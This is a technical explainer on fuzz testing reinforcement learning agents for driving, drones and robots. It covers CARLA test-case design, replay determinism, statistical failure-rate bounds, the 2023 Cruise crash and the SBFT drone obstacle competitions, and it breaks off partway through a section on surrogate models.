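# Fuzz testing of reinforcement learning agents for driving, drones and robots

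## Why trained agents need a search for failures

Fuzz testing is an automated way of finding inputs that make a system fail. Software engineers developed it for ordinary programs, and researchers have since adapted it to reinforcement learning agents that steer cars, fly drones and move robots. These agents learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the most reward. A fuzzer starts an agent from thousands of slightly different situations in the simulator and records the ones in which the agent collides, falls or misses its goal.

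### How an agent learns and runs

For example, an agent might have to drive a car 200 metres along a two-lane city street to a junction at about 10 metres a second. Another car in the neighbouring lane may cut in ahead of it. Ten times a second, the agent receives a description of the scene and picks a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. Each run, called an episode, ends when the car reaches the junction, hits something or runs out of time.

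The formal model behind this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states. In the street example a state holds the car's speed, its place in the lane, and the gap to the other car.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the steering and pedal settings.
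- $P$ gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. It covers both the physics of the car and whatever the other driver may do.
- $R$ is the reward. Suppose the car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 100 points for a collision.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

The "Markov" part is the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and not on anything earlier (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022, *MDPFuzz*). So the present state has to contain everything that matters. If a pedestrian has just stepped behind a parked van and the car's sensors have lost her, a state built only from current sensor readings leaves her out, even though the agent still needs to know she is there.

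The agent's decision rule is its policy, written $\pi$, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the expectation runs over the starting states that the agent meets in training and over all the chance events that follow. The discount factor matters more than it may seem to. A collision ten seconds away lies 100 steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ its penalty of 100 points counts as about 37 points today; with $\gamma = 0.95$ it counts as about 0.6, less than the reward for one more metre of road.

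Several algorithms do the training. One of the oldest, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step it nudges that estimate towards what actually happened, an update that lecture slides hosted by MIT set out as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

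The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the agent's estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference changes the estimate. If the car holds its speed and collides with a neighbour that cuts in, the estimate for "hold speed with a car edging over" drops. The agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but it sometimes takes a random one, because otherwise it might never find out that braking early works better. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network computes the estimates instead.

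After training, engineers normally freeze the network's weights. The agent is then a fixed function from states to actions, and testers can learn what it does in a given situation only by running it in that situation.

### Why the average reward is a poor guide to safety

An agent can have a high expected reward and still fail badly in some episodes. Suppose the car reaches the junction in 999 of 1,000 episodes, scoring 200 each time, but in the remaining episode it drives 150 metres and collides, scoring 50. Its average is 199.85. An overcautious agent that never hits anything but always stops one metre short averages 199, so someone choosing by average reward would pick the agent that crashes.

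Training has the same weakness. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes contributes almost nothing to $J(\pi)$, and the agent may encounter it too rarely to learn from it. Raising the penalty for a collision helps somewhat, but the agent still gets no experience of situations that never occur in training.

Agents with good reputations still fail, at rates that an average score can hide. Kang and colleagues deliberately chose three agents with low reported failure rates and ran each from 1,000 random starting configurations. An agent that rocks an underpowered car up a hill failed 1.1% of the time, and one that walks a simulated two-legged robot over rough ground failed 1.6% of the time. The third, a driving agent called Roach, failed in 7.2% of its episodes in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator. The 7.2% includes episodes in which the car did not arrive within 200 steps,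 so it is not a collision rate. Random sampling can miss rarer failures. If an agent fails once in 10,000 starts, a test of 1,000 random episodes has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

### Nothing to check the agent against

A tester of an ordinary program has options besides searching for failures. There may be a specification that requires a function to return a sorted list, or the brakes to engage when the gap falls below some distance. The tester can also read the source code and, if the brakes fail to engage, find the line with the wrong comparison.

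A trained agent offers neither. Roach has about 1.5 million weights, and no single weight means "brake for the car that is cutting in". The reward function scores what happened but does not specify what the agent should have done. In the street example, braking gently, braking hard and easing to the right might all be fine.

Without a specification of correct behavior, researchers test image classifiers by looking for inconsistency. If a photograph and the same photograph with artificial rain on it produce different labels, at least one label is wrong. Pang and colleagues tried the equivalent on a driving agent in CARLA, forcing the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 ten-second runs. No run ended in a collision when 1% of frames were altered, and the collision rate rose to only 6% with a quarter of frames altered and 11.5% with half. Because the agent usually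 recovered, a single odd decision is weak evidence of danger, and a tester has to watch the whole episode to see where it leads.

### From fuzzing programs to fuzzing agents

Ordinary fuzzing is a loop. Suppose the target is a program that opens image files. The fuzzer keeps a pool of valid files, called seeds. It picks one, changes a few bytes (the mutation), and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file for a developer to look at. If the program doesn't crash but runs code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to the pool, since further changes to it may reach more new code. Much of fuzzing's appeal is that it requires no understanding of what the program is for.

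Each piece has a counterpart for an agent in a simulator.

| Part of the loop | Image program | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A valid image file | A starting arrangement of road, weather and vehicles |
| Mutation | Change a few bytes | Move the neighbouring car by a metre |
| One test | Open the file | Let the agent drive a whole episode |
| Feedback | Code that no earlier file reached | Lower total reward, or an unfamiliar sequence of states |
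| Failure | The program crashes | The car collides or never arrives |

Pang and colleagues compare a new sequence of states to code coverage in software fuzzing, but the analogy is imperfect in three ways.

The gap between two cars varies continuously, unlike the bytes in a file. Most small changes to it make no difference. An agent might cope when a neighbouring car cuts in with a gap of 12.0 or 12.1 metres, but brake a moment too late at 11.4. Such failures occupy regions of a continuous space, which may be narrow, so a fuzzer needs a way to estimate which changes lead towards one. It also needs to avoid impossible scenarios, such as two cars occupying the same spot.

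The second difficulty is time. A program may open a small file in milliseconds, but an episode takes as long as the simulator needs to run it. In 12 hours on the same hardware, Kang and colleagues' random tester ran about 627,000 episodes of the hill-climbing car but only 2,377 in CARLA, or roughly one every 18 seconds. A fuzzer that spends a long time choosing its next test may therefore be worthwhile in CARLA but not for the hill-climbing car. The fuzzer also cannot save time by editing an episode partway through, because the change could be physically impossible, such as a car jumping three metres sideways between two frames. Pang and colleagues therefore alter only the starting state and simulate the rest.

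Code coverage is of little use for testing trained agents, because a neural network typically runs the same multiplications and additions whether the road is empty or a child is standing in it. The agent's first decision executes nearly every line of code but reveals almost nothing about how it drives. Its behaviour does vary with the situation, so fuzzers for agents measure novelty in the states the agent passes through.

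Testing methods differ in how much of the agent the tester can see. Black-box methods use only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the simulator. White-box methods also use the network's internals. Some compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each input number would shift the agent's choice, and then change the inputs in whichever direction makes the best action less likely. Grey-box methods use some internal information but not full access. White-box methods have more information, but Kang and colleagues describe them as usually time-consuming, and an outside tester of a commercial system rarely gets the weights. The simulator's own transitions are also generally not differentiable, as Pang and colleagues point out, so a tester cannot use gradients to trace a collision back to the starting state that causes it. For these reasons, most fuzzers for agents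 are black-box or grey-box. A black-box fuzzer also works regardless of how the controller learned. Pang and colleagues ran theirs on reinforcement learning agents and on networks that had learned from labelled examples or by imitating experts.

### Where reinforcement learning is in use

Kang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning agents are increasingly deployed in driving, drone navigation and robot control. They cite research papers for this, which show that the methods work in experiments but not whether manufacturers use them in their products.

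Motional, a driverless car company, names closed-loop training and reinforcement learning as one of three pillars of its machine-learned motion planner, the component that decides where the car goes next. In closed-loop training, the model's actions affect its next inputs, as they do on a road. The company presents the planner as an early step towards a fully learned driving system. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning has a place in commercial driving development, though as one ingredient among several rather than as a single trained policy in sole charge of a car. Roach, by contrast, is a research agent that runs in a simulator.

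The two-legged walker in Kang and colleagues' experiments is also a simulated benchmark, and results on it apply to a commercial legged robot only by analogy. For aircraft, the term "MDP" can mislead, because a system can solve an MDP without reinforcement learning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, models its task as an MDP, but according to Pang and colleagues it stores its policy in a lookup table. Researchers have built neural versions to save memory, but these learned from labelled examples.

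### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Kang and colleagues motivate their study with an accident on 2 October 2023, when a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is the most useful reconstruction. It draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in the next lane struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. The car sent its brake command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. It stopped, then within a twentieth of a second started moving again to pull over, with her underneath.

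The accounts agree on the cause of the dragging. The car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Cruise adds that an error in its map contributed. *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the recall notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, places the fault in the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and covers 950 units. However, the accounts are not independent, because Cruise hired Exponent and the notice restates what Cruise had told the regulator. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false record about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

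The first impact is more disputed. Cruise calls it unavoidable, but Koopman, citing Exponent's own analysis, replies that the car would have missed her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. He also says the car had more than doubled its speed earlier, while she was crossing in front of it, because a machine-learned model predicted she would be out of the way in time. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the car was like an agent that collides in a simulator without any broken part.

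No public source establishes whether the car ran a reinforcement learning policy. Neither NHTSA's notice nor Cruise's summary mentions one, and Koopman describes the predictor only as machine learning-based. An undated Cruise job advertisement says that the company's behaviour teams combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning, so the car could have had such a component, but the advertisement doesn't show that it did or that the component contributed to the crash. The evidence supports only the description used by Kang and colleagues, who call the vehicle "learning-based".

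It is also doubtful that their fuzzers would have found this accident. The CARLA test cases in their study set the route, the weather, the car's own starting state and the positions of other vehicles, but nothing about pedestrians. To reproduce the collision, a fuzzer would have needed to control a pedestrian, and it would have needed a simulator that could model what happens when one car knocks her into the path of another.

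## What the CARLA driving simulator lets a tester vary and observe

The testers chose to leave out pedestrians, which CARLA can simulate. CARLA added pedestrian control in January 2019, according to its list of releases. Version 0.9.11, from December 2020, added rag dolls, bodies that go limp and fall under simulated physics. The published fuzzing studies vary only a small part of what the simulator offers, and their agents perceive only some of those variations.

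*CARLA*, the 2017 paper that introduced the simulator, compared a reinforcement learning agent with a network trained by imitation and a conventional driving system built from separate modules.

### Server, client and clock

CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* describes two programs: a server that runs the simulated city, and a client, which is the tester's own script, usually in Python. The client requests information from the server and sends commands to change the simulation, such as adding a vehicle or changing the sky. The fuzzer and the agent both work on the client side.

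By default the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, so test results can depend on the speed of the computer. If the agent's network takes a quarter of a second to choose an action, a car travelling at 10 metres a second moves 2.5 metres in the meantime, and that distance changes with a faster graphics card. In synchronous mode the server waits for a "tick" from the client before each step. The simulation pauses while the network computes, so the speed of the computer no longer affects the episode. However, an agent that is too slow for a real road can then still do well in the test.

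The tester also picks the length of a step. CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a tutorial, uses 0.05 seconds, in which the car in the street example covers half a metre. Longer steps make episodes faster to run, but in its standard settings the server divides each step into at most six physics calculations of a sixtieth of a second, which together cover 0.1 seconds. In longer steps, the physics lags behind the clock, and CARLA warns users against them. A newer edition of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* gives a stricter limit for a vehicle's measured vertical acceleration, which settles only when each physics calculation covers 0.01 seconds or less. A tester who lengthens the steps to save time may therefore collect failures that are caused by numerical error and would disappear with shorter steps.

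The client can observe an episode by attaching cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) to a vehicle and by reading the ground truth, the simulator's own record of where everything is. Two detectors that no real car has are the most useful to a fuzzer. The collision detector reports every contact, including what the vehicle touched and how hard. The lane detector uses the map to report each crossing of a lane marking. The tester has to decide which events count as failures, because a scrape at walking pace and a head-on impact both produce a collision event, and a proper lane change and a drift into oncoming traffic both produce a lane event.

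A module called the Traffic Manager controls every vehicle in autopilot mode, and users can adjust some of its behaviour, according to CARLA's *Traffic Manager*. In most tests, the fuzzer places a neighbouring car and the Traffic Manager then controls how it drives. CARLA (2021) announced new logic for vehicles at junctions in version 0.9.13, along with child pedestrians and car doors that can open into the path of other objects.

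### Two lines of releases

CARLA's documentation now offers version 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, the game engine that renders the scene. In April 2026, the project's list of releases still ended at 0.9.16.

Before that, CARLA had split into two lines. The older line uses Unreal Engine 4.26. Its 0.9.16 release added left-hand traffic and pedestrians in wheelchairs (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). It also connected CARLA to Cosmos Transfer1, an Nvidia model that restyles camera footage from a text prompt, so one simulated drive can yield versions with different weather or buildings. The announcement presents this mainly as a way to enlarge training data. It could also help test a camera-based agent, but restyling a finished recording is much easier than restyling every frame while the agent drives.

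The newer line began with version 0.10.0, which was less useful for fuzzing than earlier versions. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) describes much better lighting and detail but also lists many losses. The weather was fixed at daylight, so a test case that specified rain could not run as written. Town 10 was the only numbered town left, alongside a new open-cast mine. Internal tests peaked at 24 or 25 frames a second. Weather is listed as a feature again in version 1.0.

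Kang and colleagues used CARLA 0.9.15, a November 2023 release from the older line. The current version has different vehicle physics, so a collision found in 0.9.15 may not happen at the same spot in the current version.

### One test case, field by field

A CARLA test case in Kang and colleagues' study is a list of 66 numbers in four groups, and the fuzzers mutate 63 of the 66. For the street example, a test case might look like this (the values are made up):

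| Group | Starting values | A possible mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Route | From a point 200 metres before the junction to the junction itself | Move the start back by three metres |
| Weather | Heavy cloud, light rain, low sun | Thicken the fog |
| Agent's car | Centred in its lane, pointing straight ahead, stationary | Turn it by two degrees |
| Other vehicles | One car 12 metres ahead in the next lane, a van further on | Bring the car back to 11.4 metres |

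The fuzzer sends these values to the server, hands control to the agent and waits up to 200 steps for an outcome. Some mutations are impossible, so *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets CARLA reject illegal positions and discards any case that begins with a collision.

Even if each of the 63 numbers could take only two values, there would be about 9 quintillion combinations. Most will be uninteresting, but no tester can try them all. Kang and colleagues' fuzzers began from 100 seeds.

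Other studies describe the same simulator differently. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) repeated Pang and colleagues' experiments in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and report 406 dimensions for their CARLA case. The fuzzer from He and colleagues, who worked with the same driving agents as Pang and colleagues, makes small random changes to the environment, which they describe as the positions and angles of all the vehicles on the map. At six numbers per vehicle, three for position and three for angle, 406 numbers would describe about 67 vehicles.

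The number of dimensions in a test case shows how many values a tester has to keep track of, but it is a poor guide to how good the test is or how many dangerous situations it can express. In an episode of a few seconds, the agent meets a handful of vehicles at most, so a mutation that changes the position of a van six streets away has no effect on what the agent observes.

Both kinds of vector describe only the initial state. For example, an agent may respond badly to a car that cuts in after four seconds. Kang and colleagues' fields include that car's initial position but not its driver's intentions, so the fuzzer can make a cut-in more dangerous if one occurs but can't specify that one will occur. Their four groups also omit traffic-light timing, worn tyres and dirty lenses.

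A tester can do some of this by writing more code. CARLA 0.10.0 supports Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios in which one description can produce many concrete scenes. A tester could script the cut-in and let the fuzzer vary its timing and gap. The test case might then need only two or three numbers, all of which matter. But somebody has to think of the cut-in first, and fuzzing is partly meant to find situations that nobody thought of.

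### What the agents can see

Pang et al. and He et al. both tested a camera-based agent that Toromanoff et al. published in 2020. At each step, the agent receives a colour image and the car's speed, then sets the steering, throttle and brake. In training, a network first learned from labelled images to recognise things that matter for driving, such as the state of a traffic light. The agent then learned to drive through reinforcement learning, using the features that network extracts.

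Roach, the agent that Kang and colleagues tested, receives a top-down map of its surroundings instead of camera images. The map is drawn from the simulator's ground truth and shows the road, the planned route, the traffic lights and other road users. Roach also receives a few readings from its own car. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy while limiting how much any one batch of experience can change it. The name is short for "reinforcement learning coach", because its designers wanted an expert driver that camera-based agents could learn to imitate.

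CaRL is a later agent that also drives from a top-down map and learned by PPO. Its simple reward is for progress along the route and shrinks when the car breaks a rule. Kang and colleagues used CaRL as a second driver to check that a test case could be completed, rather than as an agent under test. They chose it because it failed in only 2.5% of random episodes, compared with 7.2% for Roach.

These differences determine which failures a fuzzer can find. Glare from a low sun might hide a white lorry from Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, but not from Roach, because the simulator draws the lorry on Roach's map regardless of the light. The map can even show a pedestrian behind a van, out of sight of any camera on the car. Fuzzing Roach or CaRL therefore can't reveal a failure of vision.

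In the 0.9 releases, CARLA's weather settings change what the cameras record but not how well the tyres grip. Mutating the rain or fog should therefore have no effect on an agent that drives from a map rather than camera images. Roach is such an agent, so some of the 63 numbers that Kang and colleagues' fuzzers vary probably don't affect it.

Roach is still a reasonable test subject. Many driving systems have one component that detects objects and another that plans a path around them, and testing the planner with perfect information is a sensible way to find faults in planning. When Roach hits another car, the tester knows that a misread image wasn't the cause. But its failure rate isn't directly comparable to that of a camera-based agent, which can also fail by misreading images.

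### Making a failure happen again

An engineer who receives a failing test case will want to replay it, change something, and see whether the failure goes away. Randomness in CARLA makes this harder, and as far as Mazouni and Gotlieb know, there is no way to control all of it. They give the example of a vehicle entering a junction, which takes a random direction that the tester can't set.

An agent may collide with a car that turns left across its path, then arrive safely on the replay because that car goes straight on. If two nearby cars each have three equally likely exits, the original combination comes up in one of nine replays on average. An engineer who replays the case once after retraining the agent will probably see a clean run and may wrongly credit the retraining. The engineer needs 26 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the original combination at least once. At Kang and colleagues'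 speed of 18 seconds an episode, that takes about eight minutes for one failure and 26 hours for 200, more than twice as long as their original search.

Traffic that varies between runs also makes the search less efficient. Some fuzzers favour seeds whose total reward changes a lot after a tiny mutation. If the traffic behaves differently in the two runs, the reward can change a lot without any mutation, and the fuzzer then spends time on a seed it picked because of chance differences in traffic.

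CARLA addressed at least part of this well before 2024. CARLA (2020) introduced a deterministic mode for the Traffic Manager in version 0.9.11. The tester supplies a random-number seed, and the Traffic Manager gives the same output every time the script runs, provided that the conditions stay the same and that both it and the simulated world are in synchronous mode. In *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*, corkyw10 (2021) announced "full physics determinism in synchronous mode" for the next version. CARLA's source code also contains functions to set, replace or remove a vehicle's imported route, which appear to let a tester dictate the vehicle's turns directly.

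Mazouni and Gotlieb don't name a CARLA version in their remark about junctions, so it may describe an older release, or traffic that the Traffic Manager wasn't driving. Kang and colleagues used version 0.9.15, which came after both changes. In that line of releases, a tester who turns on the right settings should be able to replay a failure with the same agent.

Keeping everything else the same is harder once the agent changes. If a retrained agent brakes half a second earlier, the car behind it slows down, and conditions differ from then on. The random numbers can differ too. The generator in CARLA's *RandomGenerator.h* produces one stream of numbers from its starting value. If several vehicles draw from the same stream, an extra draw by one changes the numbers the others get. Imported routes are more promising for keeping traffic consistent, because a car routed to turn left should turn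 left whatever the agent does.

CARLA's *Core concepts* describes a recorder that saves snapshots of a simulation and re-enacts it precisely. The replay is well suited to finding out what happened in a collision, but it can't show whether a retrained agent would have avoided the collision, because the recording fixes the agent's movements along with those of all other road users.

It is unclear whether version 1.0 is equally repeatable. The newer line switched to the Chaos physics engine in 0.10.0, so the 2021 promise of repeatability may not apply to it, and the home page of the 1.0 documentation doesn't cover repeatability. A tester can check one set-up in a few minutes by running the same test case ten times with the same agent and comparing where every vehicle ends up.

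### What a clean record costs

CARLA simulations take time to run. Mazouni and Gotlieb doubled the testing time for CARLA in one part of their study, and in another they repeated the CARLA experiments three times instead of the five used for other tasks.

Suppose a tester runs $n$ random episodes and the agent never fails. What can the tester conclude about its true failure rate, $p$? If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

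$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ episodes produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence, meaning that any higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 3% after a hundred episodes without a failure and about 0.3% after a thousand.

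At the speeds of Kang and colleagues' random tester, the rule gives these figures for CARLA and for BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot:

| | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in 12 hours | 444,764 | 2,377 |
| Time per episode | 0.1 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Bound after 12 hours with no failure | 1 in 148,000 | 1 in 790 |
| Time to reach a bound of 1 in a million | 3.4 days | 1.7 years |

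The last figure for CARLA comes from running three million episodes at 2,377 per half-day, which takes 631 days, and it assumes that the agent never fails. If the agent fails once, the same bound requires about 4.7 million episodes, or 2.7 years. Roach fails far too often for these estimates to apply to it.

A standard of one failure per million episodes is less strict than it may sound. If each episode is a 200-metre drive, as in the street example, a million episodes cover 200,000 kilometres, and an agent that only just met the standard would fail about once in that distance.

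The 1.7-year figure is for one server like Kang and colleagues', with four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. The time falls in proportion to the number of servers, so a hundred would need a little over six days. CARLA also has a mode that skips rendering. A tester could probably use it to run Roach faster, because Roach drives from a map and doesn't need camera images. The mode wouldn't work for a camera-based agent, which needs every frame.

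Choosing test cases more cleverly does not make each episode run faster. The five fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compared completed between 1,909 and 2,380 CARLA episodes in 12 hours, close to the random tester's total, because the simulator took up most of the time with every method. In BipedalWalker, where an episode takes almost no time to run, the slowest fuzzer completed 7,413 episodes and the random tester completed sixty times as many.

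The $3/n$ rule also does not apply to the fuzzer's own episodes, because it requires independent draws from one fixed distribution of situations, and a fuzzer picks each case based on earlier ones. A 15% failure rate among fuzzed episodes therefore does not estimate how often the agent fails in general, and three million fuzzed episodes without a failure would not establish the one-in-a-million bound. A tester who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate has to run two separate sets of episodes, one fuzzed and one random. The rate holds only for the mix of routes, weather and traffic from which the tester drew the random set.

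## Testing drone and aircraft controllers in simulation

Unlike cars, drones have no lanes to follow and can't pull over when something goes wrong. Learned drone controllers also differ in what they control. One network may set the speed of each motor, while another only picks the next point on the route. A tester needs to know which kind of controller it is before deciding what to vary.

### What a drone agent decides

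A quadcopter has four rotors and steers by changing their speeds. An agent can control it at any of three levels. At the lowest, the agent outputs four motor commands, typically hundreds of times a second. At the middle level, it outputs a total thrust and the body rates (how fast the drone should roll, pitch and turn), and conventional code converts these into motor commands. At the top, it outputs a velocity or a waypoint (a point to fly to), and an ordinary autopilot flies the drone. The agent in *A Vision Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) works near the top level. It has ten actions, two for linear velocity and the rest for angular velocity.

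The level at which an agent controls the drone affects which failures a tester can attribute to the agent. An agent that commands the motors has to correct for gusts itself, but if it only picks waypoints, the autopilot makes those corrections. If the drone then hits a tree, the agent may have chosen a bad waypoint, or the autopilot may have flown badly towards a good one. A tester can often find out which by comparing the path the agent commanded with the path the drone flew.

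### Turning hazards into numbers

A fuzzer can vary anything that the simulator accepts as a number. A drone test case might look like this (the values are made up):

| Hazard | Number in the test case | Starting value | A possible mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Speed and direction | 4 m/s from the west | Raise it to 5 m/s |
| Delay | Time from sensor reading to motor response | 20 milliseconds | 35 milliseconds |
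| Sensor noise | Typical error in a reading | 1 metre for GPS | 1.5 metres |
| Changed mass | Added load | None | 100 grams |
| Weak motors | Strength of each motor | 100% for all four | Cut one to 90% |
| Obstacles | Size, position and rotation | A pillar 15 metres ahead | Move it half a metre left |
| Other aircraft | Position, heading and speed | One drone crossing at 5 m/s | Turn it by three degrees |

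Two hazards that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a one-kilogram drone has four motors, each able to produce 5 newtons of lift. To hover, each motor needs to produce 2.45 newtons, or about 3.7 if the drone carries an extra half-kilogram. Weakening one motor to 70% limits it to 3.5 newtons, which is enough for the unloaded drone but not the loaded one. The loaded drone can stay up by running two of the other motors harder, but the imbalance makes it spin. A tester who changes one thing at a time would miss this failure. Anyone who found it would have to decide whether the test case is valid, since no agent could hold both height and heading.

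*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) looks for combinations of conditions that make small drones fail. Its fuzzer, SaFUZZ, adds wind, GPS errors, compass interference and motion sensor noise while the simulation runs. It then searches the results for minimum-cut sets, the smallest such combinations. The study lists 11 failures across three sets of tests. It examines how the drone moves from one state to the next, which suggests that the drone runs conventional flight software rather than a trained agent.

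Simulations can model the same hazard in very different ways. *Angle Robustness Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation in GNSS-Denied Scenarios* (2024) tests image-based drone navigation using pictures from Google Earth. The simulated drone moves 30 metres at each step, and the test shifts its position to represent the wind. This takes little computation and checks whether a controller recovers after drifting off course, but the drone never has to lean into the wind, so the test can't show whether a controller would tip over in a gust.

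Motor faults are also hard to reduce to one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) describes a real drone that flew erratically when its electronic speed controllers, the circuits that drive the motors, overheated. The drone held its height better after the team moved these circuits out onto the arms. A fixed figure of 90% would not reflect how heat builds up over a flight.

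### Choosing a simulator

Testers have four main simulators to choose from, and the right one depends mostly on the level at which the agent works.

| Simulator | What the agent commands | What a tester can set | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gym-pybullet-drones | Motor speeds, velocities or waypoints | Starting positions and angles, air drag, ground effect, downwash | Plain scenery |
| Flightmare | Motor thrusts or body rates | The drone's physical constants, obstacle size and spacing | Little support for weather or sensor faults |
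| AirSim | Anything from motors to waypoints | Wind, rain, fog, scenery, cameras | Microsoft has stopped developing the original |
| PX4 with Gazebo | Usually velocities or waypoints | Wind, sensor noise, obstacles, motor and sensor failures | Minutes per flight |

Ground effect is the extra lift a drone gets close to the floor, and downwash is the air that one drone pushes down onto another.

Unlike the other three, PX4 is an autopilot that real drones use. Gazebo, a separate program, simulates the drone's body and surroundings. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) explains that PX4 receives sensor data from the simulated world and controls a virtual vehicle in it. PX4 can do this entirely in software or with physical flight hardware in the loop. A tester can therefore run a learned agent with the code that would carry out its commands on a real drone.

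Simulation this realistic is slow. One PX4 test can take several minutes, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). At three minutes a flight, a tester could run 240 flights in 12 hours, about a tenth of the number that Kang and colleagues' random tester ran in CARLA. Even if none of the 240 failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.25% by the $3/n$ rule. The same paper partly addresses this with a simpler simulator that estimates the flight path with the same planner and runs about ten times faster. Its tool tries each test there first and runs only the promising ones in Gazebo.

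An agent that commands motors doesn't need any of this for a first search. A tester could run it in gym-pybullet-drones, where simulating the physics takes little compute, then repeat the failures in a more detailed simulator and discard those caused by the simpler physics.

Maintenance is a weak point of these tools. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would archive AirSim. Its successors are Colosseum, a community version of the original code, and Project AirSim, which began as a Microsoft product and is now open source under another company. Flightmare and gym-pybullet-drones come from university groups. Researchers still used Flightmare in 2026, but that doesn't show that anyone is fixing its bugs. PX4 is the most likely of the four to stay maintained because drone makers depend on it, but the test set-ups built around it can still become outdated. A 2026 study of PX4 ran its simulations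 on Ubuntu 18.04, whose standard support ended in 2023.

### The obstacle competitions

The best-documented searches for drone failures come from competitions at the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) workshop. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Entrants tested PX4 and its obstacle-avoidance module by submitting programs that place boxes along a drone's route to make it crash or fly within 1.5 metres of a box.

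Seven numbers describe each box: length, width, height, three coordinates and a rotation angle. The rules allow up to four boxes, which must stand on the ground, be taller than 10 metres, fit within a marked area, not overlap and leave a way through. Each program could simulate 200 flights for each of six missions, with a limit of 500 seconds a flight, so one mission could take up to almost 28 hours of simulation.

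The organisers then picked up to 20 of each program's tests per mission and flew every valid one five times, because the same test doesn't always produce the same flight. A flight earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 metres of a box, 2 points within a metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. The score for a test was

$$\text{score} = \frac{10 \times \text{average points}}{(\text{number of boxes})^2 \times \text{average flight time}}.$$

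When time is measured in minutes, a two-minute test that earns the full 5 points on every run scores 6.25 with two boxes and 1.56 with four. The formula favours simple tests, which are easier for a developer to understand and for a flight crew to set up outdoors. A further penalty applied when several tests produced nearly identical flights.

WOGAN-UAV, which uses a generative neural network, won with 53.69 points. TUMB, which builds obstacle layouts with a tree search, scored 52.00. The gap is too small to show that one method is better, and the ranking changed from mission to mission. DeepHyperion-UAV came fourth overall with 21.31 points but first on the hardest mission. All seven programs, including the organisers' baseline, found some failures.

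None of this work tested a reinforcement learning agent. Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), a set of slides on one later entry, identifies the route planner as 3DVFH\*, a conventional algorithm that looks for open directions around the drone and searches a few moves ahead. However, *Tool Competition* (2025), from the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST), lists an entry that used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to decide where to put the obstacles.

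Later editions of the competition kept the same target, PX4's avoidance system. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) reports on two entries and a baseline across three missions. The joint call for 2026, ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, is again for tests of this system.

### Predicting which flights are worth simulating

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tried to save simulation time on the same target by training a small neural network to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. The network takes ten numbers, five for each of two boxes, and returns a distance in metres.

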